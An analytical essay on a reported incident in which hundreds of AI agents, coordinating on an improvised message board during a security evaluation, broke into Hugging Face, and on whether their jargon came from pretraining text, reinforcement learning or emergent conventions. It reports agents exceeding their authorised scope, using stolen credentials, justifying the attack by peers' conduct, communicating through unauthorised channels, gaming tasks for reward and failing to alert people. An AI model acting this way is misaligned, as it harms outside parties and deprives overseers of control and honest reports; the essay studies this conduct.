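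Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and saw no agent conclude that breaking into Hugging Face was part of its task.

One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". It treated the other agents' behaviour as permission, or at least as an excuse.

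An appeal to the greater good gets weaker as more agents take part, because one more agent is likely to add little when hundreds are already searching the same systems. The argument from what peers are doing gets stronger with every agent that joins, even if the attack is producing nothing. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board joined. By the afternoon of July 11, a newcomer looking for examples would have found hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face and hardly any holding back.

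At least one agent held back. In METR's paraphrase, it worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. A second agent had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It decided not to do so because of the ethical risk, but it kept using other stolen credentials. METR concludes that ethical objections rarely made a real difference to what agents did.

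The clearest exception is the veto of the email to a dataset's owner. The agent that vetoed it, which posted under the name 38148C, advised getting the data only through Hugging Face itself. An agent that METR calls 38148c had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and later worked out how to get the first files off the company's servers. If the two names belong to one agent, the agent that vetoed the email also helped start the attack. METR says only that the agent behind the veto probably took part in the attack.

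The agents also left Hugging Face and its users out of their calculation. The "expected aggregate" KAM1196A wrote about was made up of other agents and their scores. If H is the harm to people outside the board, measured on the same scale as the agents' passes, the attack has a net benefit only if N × d > p + H. H was clearly large here, since the agents got into private databases and code.

### How agents treated one another, and people

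Agents were generous toward each other. METR noticed no free-riding, by which it means an agent working only for itself while encouraging others to do the work that benefits everyone. Agents preferred work that would also help with their own tasks, and a small number stuck to those tasks, but in most cases they shared what they found with no clear benefit to themselves. When the board's founder learned that PHASEONE[big] had the same task and far more budget, it handed over its notes and let the newcomer take over the research. A few agents struck explicit bargains, such as offering to watch over another agent's files in return for the same, but these were a very small part of the traffic.

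The finding about free-riding is weaker than the one about help, though. METR searched every transcript for agents that helped others but did not do the same for agents that shirked. OpenAI had also selected most of the transcripts by searching for use of the board, so agents that ignored the board altogether would rarely appear.

Some agents treated sharing as a duty. METR paraphrases one as thinking that it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself, because the others had their own tasks and deadlines. The same agent noted that the board was risky because nobody had told them to help one another.

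METR found no agent that tried to alert a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it, and none of those looked for a way to reach someone. According to the analysis agent, some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One found what it called a "massive real HF security breach artifact" and asked itself, "We can notify? No user." It then decided not to use the secrets it had found. Another agent found a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted the call to the message board.

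## The case that the language is inherited from human text

People were using nearly every word that METR quotes from the July board long before any agent wrote it. On the inheritance view, that is most of the explanation for the agents' language. The models behind the agents had learned to continue human text, and people have written vast numbers of notes to colleagues about programs that won't work. An agent that finds a shared board writes the same kind of note.

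An early message fits this account well. An agent called 10147 posted it to the board on the morning of July 9, just after its virtual computer had crashed and restarted. The message began `zzASK10147_COLLECTIVE_HAS_ANYONE_SEEN`, then described the fault and asked what had triggered it. Apart from "collective", this is how people open threads on support forums. Other agents asked follow-up questions, and 10147 wrote up what it knew.

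The format of the messages has a precedent in code. Programmers in many languages name constants in capital letters with underscores between the words, as in MAX_RETRY_COUNT, and code repositories are full of these names. A model trained on this code has many examples to draw on when it has to fit a sentence into a directory name, where spaces are awkward.

Inheritance also explains habits that serve no purpose on the board. When the agent 38148c first got files off Hugging Face's servers, it wrote "BOOM! It works." in its reasoning, and another agent reacted to the discovery of the board with "OH MY GOD!" No other agent could read these exclamations. But people write this way about breakthroughs, so a model trained to predict human text could pick up the habit even if it never helped with a task.

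### What is known about the training text

This argument holds only if the models were trained on such text, and there is good public evidence that language models in general are. The Pile, a training dataset that the research group EleutherAI published in 2020, contains GitHub code, Stack Exchange questions and answers, Hacker News discussions, chat logs from Ubuntu's support channels and internal emails from the energy company Enron. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, also lists web forum conversations among its examples of pretraining documents.

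Much less is public about OpenAI's 2026 models. OpenAI signed agreements with Reddit and Stack Overflow in 2024 that give it access to posts from both sites, but the agreements do not show what any particular model was trained on. METR notes that OpenAI removed some context about the training and use of HPIM, the research model behind most of the agents. METR's report gives no figures for how much forum discussion, incident reporting or fiction HPIM was trained on.

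The language may also come partly from AI text, since by 2026 the web held a lot of writing by older models. Marks and colleagues expect that if developers left an assistant's emotional language alone, it would mimic what was common in pretraining, "especially of previous generation AI assistants". Some of what looks like a human habit may have reached HPIM through another model.

### Earlier uses of five words

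Games popularized the word "permadeath," which means that a character who dies stays dead and the player cannot go back to a saved game. On the board, the word appeared as a condition for a test in which an agent had to take down its own target. METR does not say whether the agent was to accept losing its run or only its target, but either way the word keeps its gaming sense of a loss that no saved copy can undo.

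The agents took "poisoned" further from its human uses, and on the board it described an agent that had seen its flag by a forbidden route. Machine-learning researchers would normally call a model "contaminated" if it has seen the answers to a test. In the programming language Rust, a lock becomes poisoned if the part of the program holding it crashes, and the program then treats whatever the lock protects as suspect, even if nothing is wrong with it. American lawyers speak of the "fruit of the poisonous tree" when a court excludes evidence because of how police obtained it, which is close to the objection the agents expected from the scorer. The agents applied the word to themselves instead of to data or evidence, but kept the idea that an improper history can spoil a good result.

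In computer science, an oracle is a source of answers that a program cannot work out itself, and software testers use the word for any means of determining whether an output is right. METR tentatively reads "oracle" on the board as the information gained from an experiment, which would shift the meaning slightly from the source to the answer. But the agents may have kept the original meaning. One considered what would happen "if we staged an oracle", and another wrote that ending its run "yields oracle for team". Both phrases make sense if an oracle is a device for getting information about the scorer.

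HOLD kept nearly the same meaning it has in human text. Launch controllers call a hold to stop a countdown, and on Debian Linux an administrator can put a package on hold so that the system won't change it. The agents used HOLD with one another in almost exactly the Debian sense, for packages in their shared store.

A veto normally belongs to an office, such as a president or a permanent member of the UN Security Council, but any agent on the board could cast one. Open-source software projects are a closer model. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many of them, lets contributors announce a change and go ahead if nobody objects. A qualified member's vote against a code change counts as a veto if it comes with a technical reason. One agent on the board used the same form of procedure but allowed about 40 seconds, while Apache normally leaves votes open for at least 72 hours to give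 others a chance to object.

These word histories are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any English word has an earlier use and a reader who searches hard enough can find a plausible source for most new uses. "Poisoned", for example, has several possible sources. The appearance of HOLD, VETO, GO and "owner" together is stronger evidence, since people use these words together when they run launches, software releases and emergency repairs. Even so, agents that kept overwriting one another's files would have needed words for waiting, objecting and giving permission, whatever text they had been trained on.

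### A character learned from text

A model can learn characters as well as words from text. To predict how a forum discussion continues, it has to predict the people in it, including their aims and temperaments. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. According to their theory, the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

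The theory predicts that training a model on a request and a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. This fits a surprising finding. When researchers trained models to slip insecure code into answers to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the requests openly asked for insecure code. Someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is following instructions.

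Marks and colleagues also point to models that describe themselves as if they were human. One Claude model running a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order itself, wearing a blazer and tie. In another case, someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training would have encouraged this goal, so the model probably took it from stories about AI.

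On this theory, an agent on the July board was playing a role that its situation suggested, such as a stuck engineer or a team coordinator. Marks and colleagues list the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself as a trait that seldom appears in fiction, so an agent that discovered hundreds of near-copies of itself would have had few AI characters to imitate. Human teams would be the obvious substitute, which could be why agents congratulated one another and apologised for false alarms.

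The talk of sacrifice fits this theory less well. Human stories about sacrifice are usually heroic, but "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice" sounds more like an economist. Pretraining text includes economists' writing too, so either style is consistent with the theory. A refusal would also have been consistent with it, since people often refuse such requests. To predict anything about the board, a researcher would have to say beforehand which character a given message will bring out.

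The clipped reasoning fits even less well. Some people take notes in phrases like "Need decide", but most human writing doesn't look like this. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat their chains of thought as part of the Assistant's behaviour, and so whether the theory predicts that this reasoning will stay readable.

They are also unsure how complete the theory is, and some of their explanations of awkward cases make it hard to refute. For instance, when a model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they suggest that it is still portraying a human-like character but can't do it well. The best support for the theory comes from studies of models' internal states, which found that the Assistant shares many representations with characters from pretraining text. METR could not look for this in HPIM, the July agents' main model, because it had no access to the model itself.

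### What happens when the training text changes

Similarities between agents' messages and human writing cannot show that one caused the other. Testing that requires changing the training text and retraining the model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this by training four models that differed only in their training text about AI systems. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

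The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. One model got this text unaltered. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters as evil, about 9% of the main collection, and replaced them with others. The remaining two models got the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behaved well. Both sets included imitation research papers, news articles and science fiction.

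The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned with what developers want and one misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the topics of the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would carry over to them.

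| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% both indicate little preference. Adding stories of bad AI raised the score by 6 points in the situations they covered and had no effect elsewhere. Stories of good AI had a far larger effect, which extended to situations they didn't cover. This suggests that having too few good examples mattered more than having too many bad ones.

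All four models then received the same training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of good AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI also did better than the unaltered-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct, but they also found that adding such stories in some other ways left a lasting increase in misalignment.

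So pretraining text can shape what a model chooses, and later training does not always erase the effect. This is weak evidence about the July board, though, because these models answered single multiple-choice questions, never used tools or met other agents, and had no RL on long tasks in their later training. The experiment also measured only choices, so it is not evidence about where words like HOLD and "permadeath" came from.

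### How a small tendency can grow

A tendency that is weak in a single answer may become stronger on a message board, where one agent's output becomes another's input. A language model infers what kind of text it is continuing from the earlier messages, so if the first few are terse and in capitals, the next one probably will be too.

Suppose that an agent facing an empty board has odds O₀ of writing in this style, and that each clipped message it reads multiplies the odds by r. After n such messages the odds are

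Oₙ = O₀ × rⁿ

If the agent starts with a 5% chance, the odds are 1 to 19. If each message doubles the odds, five messages raise them to 32 to 19, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a few early messages could make an unusual style normal.

The same feedback suppresses the style if the early messages are in plain sentences. It makes each board more uniform than its members' starting habits would, but it does not favour capitals over sentences across many boards. The July agents' two boards both ended up in capitals. If each independently had a 5% chance of that, both would do so about once in 400 tries. Either the agents already had a strong tendency to write this way, which could come from pretraining or later training, or one board copied the other.

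Reasons can spread the same way styles do. Marks and colleagues describe a version of this within a single reply: once a model has begun by agreeing to a harmful request, it tends to continue in that direction because that is the likely continuation. An agent that reads a series of messages from volunteers and grateful teammates may likewise tend to volunteer. METR's counts of messages and motives are not enough to tell whether this happened in July.

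### Human voices on a forum for AI agents

A forum for AI agents should be a good place to see what models have taken from human forums. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site open only to AI agents, launched on January 28, 2026. Within days, accounts there had founded a religion based on crustaceans, issued manifestos against humanity and appeared to invent a private language. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding by Feng and colleagues that agents drift from their assigned roles towards the wider behaviour in their training data, which is what we would expect if the language is inherited from human text.

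But people could also post on Moltbook, because its poor security let them write as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for signs of this in the timing of posts. The agents ran on a system called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. A person who tells an agent to post can do so at any time, which breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

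CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a CoV of about 0.2. With gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is the same, but the CoV is about 1.3. Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts over 14 days, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human", which agents used for their owners, came from the platform's own instructions, which suggested sharing something they had helped their human with. The origin of the talk about private languages is unclear, because Li could not classify the account that first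 mentioned one, and this theme declined less than the others after a 44-hour shutdown of the site.

The method is less reliable than these percentages suggest. In a version of the paper dated five days earlier, Li had classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. For the later version, Li covered more days, required more posts per account and left comments out of the timing analysis. In the earlier version, accounts with irregular timing also scored higher on other signs of human involvement, such as promotional content, but this link disappeared in the later one.

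That left the shutdown as Li's main check. Every agent needed new login details afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li concludes from this that people came back first. Elsewhere, Li reports that the share of accounts with regular timing rose over the first few days, and attributes this to automated agents that needed no reconfiguring and resumed before people did. The figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other.

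Despite these problems, Moltbook is a reason to be cautious about forum-like language from agents, because a person may have asked them to write it. This is much less of a concern with the July messages, because METR could trace them to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

Moltbook is also a poor place to look for growing tendencies. Li found that in threads started by autonomous accounts, the features of an opening post faded with a half-life of 0.72 replies, so about 38% was left after one reply. But 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and only 267 threads went beyond direct replies. The July agents had much more time to influence one another, because many read and answered messages for days while working on shared projects.

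### New words from old parts

The board seems to have had a few terms that nobody had written before, such as RESETWATCH and `firstflagPOISONED`. Agents cannot have copied these, but defenders of the inheritance view can reply that text also supplies patterns for making new words. In a 1958 experiment, the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a wug. Most could say that two of them were wugs, although they had never heard the plural, because they knew the rule.

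RESETWATCH follows a similar rule. English has "storm watch" and "neighbourhood watch", and programmers call a program that monitors another a watchdog. An agent that has learned these terms can coin RESETWATCH. The mix of lower case and capitals in `firstflagPOISONED` also has precedents in programmers' variable names.

This answers the objection well, but it explains only how an agent could form the word RESETWATCH. RESETLOG or CRASHWATCH would have followed the same patterns, so we have to look at what happened on the board to explain why RESETWATCH caught on.

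The reply also makes the inheritance view harder to test. If new combinations of old parts count as inherited, only a term with no human pattern behind it would be evidence against the view. METR's examples include no clear case of such a term, and even the unexplained BIND_FORGE consists of two ordinary words that programmers use.

### Tracing messages to their sources

METR did not try to trace the July messages to particular training text, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope of its investigation. It did link some wording to material in the agents' contexts, such as the program name behind PHASEONE. Agents also read the paper describing ExploitGym during their runs and based their beliefs about the scorer on it. This is also inheritance from human text, but through the agents' contexts, as with "my human" on Moltbook. Removing something from the pretraining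 text would not stop an agent from picking it up from its context.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would check whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific RL runs, and a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Tracing the board's language to pretraining would be hard. Words like HOLD and VETO occur in so many documents that finding them in HPIM's training text would reveal almost nothing about which documents influenced the model. Longer or stranger phrases would be better candidates for tracing. But OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted HPIM and closed it to research, so even its own researchers cannot currently use the model to test a suspected source.

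## The case that reinforcement learning produced it

OpenAI writes that it trained HPIM, the model behind most of the July agents, "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other capabilities. This happened before the model encountered ExploitGym. Supporters of the RL view look to this training to explain the agents' habits. An agent that keeps working on a hopeless task, writes in clipped phrases and helps any agent it meets may be doing what earned rewards in training, rather than imitating a forum thread or deciding each time that helping is a good idea.

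This view explains phrases like "Need decide" better than the inheritance view does, because RL can make a rare style common if it occurs alongside success. It may also explain why agents joined in so readily. METR noticed that newcomers often took on part of the group's work without deliberating much about whether it would help their own task, which looks more like habit than calculation.

### How rewards can change a model's language

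Language drift is movement away from ordinary language when training rewards success at a task and not readable wording. A simple training objective shows how it happens:

J = E[R] − c × E[T] − β × KL(p, p₀)

Training adjusts the model to maximise J. E[R] is the average reward, E[T] is the average number of tokens in a message, and c is the penalty per token. The last term penalises departures from the original model's language by comparing p, the model in training, with p₀, the same model before RL. KL is the average of log(p(m)/p₀(m)) over the messages m that the model now writes. It is zero if the model writes exactly as before, and it grows as the model favours messages it used to write rarely. The number β sets the weight of this last penalty.

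Suppose an agent can ask for help in a full sentence of 20 tokens or a clipped phrase of 8. Both bring the same help and a reward of 1, minus 0.01 per token, so the sentence scores 0.80 and the phrase 0.92 before the penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model wrote the sentence 95% of the time and the phrase 5% of the time, the penalty is about 3 × β for a model that always uses the phrase, but only about 0.05 × β for one that always uses the sentence.

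| Penalty β | Score if the model always writes the sentence | Score if it always writes the clipped phrase | Share of clipped phrases that maximises J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.89 | over 99% |
| 0.04 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 51% |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 15% |

The last column shows the share of clipped phrases when the model can use both forms. It is calculated by multiplying the original odds of a clipped phrase by e^(0.12/β), where 0.12 is the phrase's advantage before the penalty. The sentence starts to score higher than the phrase when β reaches about 0.041. Even at a β of 0.10, where the sentence scores clearly higher, training triples the share of clipped phrases from 5% to 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small saving per message can greatly change a model's style if the penalty is weak.

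OpenAI's report mentions neither a per-token penalty nor one of this kind, so there is no direct evidence that its training rewarded brevity. Training could still have rewarded it indirectly. An agent with a limited budget can try more approaches if it uses fewer tokens on each, so terse attempts may succeed more often even if no scorer counts tokens.

Pressure to use fewer tokens would also explain only part of the July style. Tokenizers tend to split unusual strings into many small tokens, so a row of capitals and underscores may use as many tokens as the plain sentence it replaces. Saving tokens would explain dropping "the" and "to", but not writing in capitals. Directory names on the board also had a character limit, and METR thinks agents sometimes tried to post messages that were too long and failed. An agent that runs into such a limit can learn to be brief on the spot, without being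 trained to.

### The Facebook bots that stopped speaking English

The best-known case of language drift comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), a paper by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI research lab. They built programs that bargained in English over a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each program had its own values for the items and could not see the other's. The programs first learned to imitate several thousand negotiations between people, and then trained by RL, with the value of the items they won as the reward.

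When the researchers let both bargainers learn at once, their language moved away from English. In an exchange that became famous, one of them repeatedly said "balls have zero to me to me to me", and went on repeating "to me". The reward did not favour English, and each program was adapting to a partner that was also changing.

The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, for which English was essential. To keep the bots using English, they kept one bargainer fixed as an imitator of human negotiators while the other learned, and mixed in more training on the human dialogues. The paper had already described this remedy when news stories in the summer of 2017 claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, objected at the time that changing the settings of an experiment is not the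 same as shutting down an AI.

The fixed partner worked roughly like the penalty in the formula, because a learner that strayed too far from English could no longer communicate with it. A company that trains one large model to work with copies of itself has no fixed partner by default, since both sides of the conversation are the same changing model. This is closer to the Facebook setup that went wrong.

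But the Facebook drift was towards repetition, which made messages longer. Without a penalty for length, language can drift in any direction, not just towards terseness. The July messages also stayed much closer to English than the Facebook bargainers' messages did. If RL changed the agents' language, something limited the change, whether a penalty on such changes, the large amount of ordinary text that agents read while working, or the usefulness of English for describing software.

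### Strange words with no one to read them

A model's language can drift without a second agent. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, read the chains of thought of OpenAI's reasoning models for *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. These models learn by RL to reason at length before answering. Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" kept turning up in odd places, and some passages made little sense as English.

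These models were reasoning alone, so the words cannot have been a convention or code shared with other agents. Training had apparently made the words habitual. RL is the obvious candidate, because it rewarded the answers and put few constraints on the wording of the reasoning. However, finding a strange word in a finished model doesn't show which stage of training introduced it, and a word that is useless to a reader might still help the model reason.

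None of these words appears in the July reasoning excerpts that METR published, which use mostly ordinary technical English with parts of the grammar missing. So the 2025 finding makes it more believable that solitary training can produce unusual language, but it isn't an earlier example of the July style.

### Private reasoning beside public messages

If agents had clipped their messages as a code for readers, their private reasoning should have been in fuller English. METR's excerpts allow a rough comparison. When the founder of the main board learned that a newcomer had the same task, it thought, "New exact duplicate PhaseOne[big]! We should respond with notes, collaborate." One of its replies to the newcomer included this:

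`CAN_SHARE_STATE_FILE_VIA_BOARD_CHUNKS`

Both leave out words that a careful writer would include. The thought has spaces, punctuation and normal capitals, and it spells out "duplicate", which the newcomer had shortened to DUP in its own message. Elsewhere, both leave out the same small words. "We need set decision threshold" lacks "to" and "a". "Need discuss team", from the agent that was considering whether to email a dataset's owner, lacks "to", "with" and "a".

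| Feature | Private reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Small words left out | Often | Usually |
| Capitals and underscores | Rare | Common |
| Names of sender and recipient | No | Often |
| Local words such as "poisoned" and "oracle" | Yes | Yes |

This table summarises METR's few excerpts, which METR chose for their content rather than their grammar. METR also cut many of them with ellipses, so they may look more abrupt than the originals, but the missing "to" in "We need set decision threshold" is not the result of a cut.

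The simplest reading is that clipped grammar was a general habit, and that the agents added the capitals and address lines for the board. But agents spent days reading terse messages, and the style could have spread from the board into their reasoning. METR provides a small check on this by quoting the founder's thoughts from before it had posted anything or knew of any other board. The founder was already dropping articles, in phrases like "Internal Artifactory might host more repos" and "other agents may solve same or related tasks", so it had not learned the habit from other agents.

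The next day, the same agent wrote, "Need understand marker". This is more clipped than the earlier lines, so reading the board may have strengthened the habit. But the agent was also in the middle of a technical test by then, and people write shorter notes during tests too. A few lines from one agent aren't enough to show how much the board contributed.

A habit that predates the board doesn't have to come from RL. Pretraining data includes engineers' notes, and the founder's mild clipping could be an example of a habit inherited from them. The inheritance view explains "Need understand marker" less well, because few English speakers would write that even in a hurry.

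### What OpenAI has disclosed about collaboration training

There is better evidence that RL taught the agents to work together than that it taught them to be brief. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company trains its frontier models to communicate through an official collaboration tool, which lets a model divide a task among a few helper agents.

When OpenAI reviewed old training runs after the incident, it found that some models had also learned, in rare cases, to use improvised channels when the collaboration tool was switched off. An agent would write a note into shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test how the system worked. Another agent would find the note, conclude that other agents were present and start using the same place to collaborate. OpenAI believes the models first generalised this behaviour from the collaboration tool, where working with other agents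 is useful, and says training then reinforced it.

The July model's training history makes this more plausible. OpenAI says it trained the model while agents had an unintended message board in the company's package store. Rebuilding the store in July erased the old messages but not anything the model had learned from using them. When agents set up a new board within days, they may have been repeating a practice that had worked before.

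OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication over one of the training runs behind the model, the only run for which it gives this measurement. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, though it should have climbed if RL had been steadily increasing the model's tendency to make such contact. More serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Perhaps the model already tended to make contact when this run began, and the run taught it to do more with the contact. An equally good explanation is that few training tasks offered a usable channel, which would keep the overall rate flat whatever the model was inclined to do.

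These disclosures come from the company responsible, and nobody outside it has confirmed them. METR did not see the technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. METR's own evidence is a researcher's remark that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which is consistent with OpenAI's account but adds no detail. Popular retellings go further and state as fact that messaging and internet access raised the model's scores in training. OpenAI says training reinforced the use of improvised channels, which fits that claim, but it has not published a comparison of scores with and without the board.

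### Why would training reward an agent for helping others?

Reinforcement learning easily explains why an agent would ask for help. An agent that gets a missing file from another agent is more likely to succeed, and training strengthens whatever it did to succeed, including the request. It is less obvious why training would strengthen the other agent's reply.

In the simple version of RL introduced earlier, training strengthens an attempt in proportion to R − b, its reward minus the average. Suppose ten agents work on the same task and only one finds the answer. Its reward is 1 and the average is 0.1, so its attempt gets a weight of 0.9. If it shares the answer and all ten succeed, the average rises to 1 and its weight falls to 0. Training under this rule would teach agents to collect others' answers and withhold their own. If the agents had different tasks, sharing an answer would not change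 the weight of the agent that shared it. Yet the July agents shared freely, and METR noticed no free-riding.

The collaboration tool could explain how reinforcement learning produced this reasoning. Helpers that a model starts for a single task are probably scored on the overall result, although OpenAI does not explain how it scores them. If so, training would reward a helper for abandoning its own part to rescue another's whenever the whole task succeeds. A model that applied this behavior on the message board would treat agents with separate tasks as teammates and would sometimes give up its own run for them.

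Trained habits of persistence and collaboration might then conflict. KAM1196A, which hesitated over a promised sacrifice, described wanting both to keep its remaining budget and to honour its commitment to the others. Persistence would favour the first and collaboration the second. The quotation would also fit an ordinary human dilemma learned from text. OpenAI has published nothing about sacrifice in training, so the link from the tool to experiments in which agents risked themselves is a guess.

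### What persistence adds

OpenAI now describes its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient. In the July evaluation, it found that agents rarely gave up. They could be more likely to join the message board when tasks were harder and when they used more tokens for reasoning.

Some of this follows from the extra time alone. If, for illustration, an agent has a 2% chance of coming across the board in each hour of work, it has an 18% chance over ten hours and a 64% chance over fifty. A long-running agent would therefore be more likely to end up on the board even if its inclinations never changed. Persistence training adds to this time by keeping an agent working on a task it might otherwise abandon.

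RL also seems to have changed how agents used the time. OpenAI reports that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could only test from outside. It gained access to the library itself, submitted a copy and earned the reward. Another had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social-media site, but the interface had no way to do this, so the agent took control of the underlying system and changed the time there. OpenAI says the model received a reward in cases like these, and that such probing became more frequent over one of the runs.

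This is good evidence that RL contributed to the agents' readiness to go around obstacles. It is weaker evidence about greater-good reasoning, because in both cases the agent was working alone to complete its own task. An agent with these habits could have joined the attack on Hugging Face without caring about its peers. Most of the reasons METR counted among the agents that joined concerned the scorer or task solutions.

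### GPT-5.6 Sol joined too

One objection to the RL view is that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, also used the board and took part in the attack. If the behavior came from a research model's unusual training, a commercial model should not have behaved the same way.

Sol may well have had a milder version of the same training. OpenAI says that it trains its frontier models in general to use the collaboration tool, and that improvised channels appeared in the training of "some OpenAI models", without naming them all. This weakens the objection to the RL view, but it also means that Sol is not the untrained comparison that would show whether the training mattered.

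METR's figures suggest that the two models may differ in degree. OpenAI searched for transcripts that showed use of the board and found 1,196, of which 122 (about 10%) came from Sol. METR says that Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. If both numbers are right, a Sol agent on the board was roughly half as likely to join the attack as an HPIM agent. OpenAI says that the two models are comparable in scale, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. However, METR's 5% is approximate, and the two groups may have had different budgets or starting times.

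An agent's instructions also affect its behavior. In July both models ran without the safeguards and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for its products. In later preliminary tests, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its coding product cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI does not say that it retrained the models for these tests. So even if RL had instilled the tendency, how often it appeared depended on the agent's instructions and software. OpenAI gives no matching figure for jargon or for helping other agents.

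METR notes that other companies' agents have made similar improvised boards in other incidents. Details of OpenAI's collaboration tool can't explain those boards, but RL training for long tasks still could, because other developers use it too. The inheritance view can explain them equally well, because all these companies also train on human text.

### Training cannot have picked the local words

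A more serious difficulty is that RL could not have taught the agents what "poisoned" and RESETWATCH would mean in their ExploitGym runs. ExploitGym was an evaluation, when a model's parameters normally stay fixed, so any effect RL had on the agents came before they started. The board's sense of "poisoned" depended on a belief about the scorer that agents took from the ExploitGym paper during their runs, and RESETWATCH was a response to crashes that began on July 9. Training could still have made agents quick to shorten a phrase or to trust a word that another agent was using.

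Training leaves the same gap in explaining the rise of the mailbox. Shared training may explain why two agents came up with the idea separately, and a trained readiness to cooperate may explain why another agent was willing to copy it. Neither explains why that agent named its copy INBOX rather than MAILBOX. It had just looked inside an inbox, so the explanation has to include what it saw on the board.

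## The case that agents form conventions by interacting

The agent that looked inside another's inbox and then made its own had an obvious reason to copy the name, because it wanted to leave and receive messages where other agents would look. Almost any name would have worked as long as other agents already used it. Once a few agents have settled on INBOX, each newcomer has a reason to follow them, and each copy makes that reason slightly stronger for the next. On the interaction view, most of the board's local vocabulary arose this way, without anyone having to plan or direct it.

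According to Baronchelli, sharing expressions spares agents from explaining everything anew when they meet repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate. He expects some conventions to appear under those conditions, though the particular terms may be unpredictable. The July agents met all three conditions, and their old messages stayed on the board even when a restart wiped an agent's own memory. If he is right, it is unsurprising that 1,200 such agents developed jargon.

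### The naming game

Baronchelli and four colleagues showed in 2006 how little agents need for this. They studied a version of the naming game, in which a population of N simple programs tries to agree on a name for one object. All of them start with an empty list of names. At each step the simulation picks two at random, one as speaker and one as hearer, and they follow these rules:

1. The speaker says a name from its list, chosen at random, or invents one if its list is empty.
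2. If the hearer doesn't know the name, the game fails and the hearer adds the name to its list.
3. If the hearer knows the name, the game succeeds and both of them delete every other name.

Here is a possible run with four agents and two competing names.

| Game | What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents INBOX and says it to B, who doesn't know it | INBOX | INBOX | none | none |
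| 2 | C invents MAILBOX and says it to D, who doesn't know it | INBOX | INBOX | MAILBOX | MAILBOX |
| 3 | A says INBOX to C, who doesn't know it | INBOX | INBOX | both | MAILBOX |
| 4 | D says MAILBOX to B, who doesn't know it | INBOX | both | both | MAILBOX |
| 5 | C says INBOX to B, who knows it | INBOX | INBOX | INBOX | MAILBOX |
| 6 | B says INBOX to D, who doesn't know it | INBOX | INBOX | INBOX | both |
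| 7 | A says INBOX to D, who knows it | INBOX | INBOX | INBOX | INBOX |

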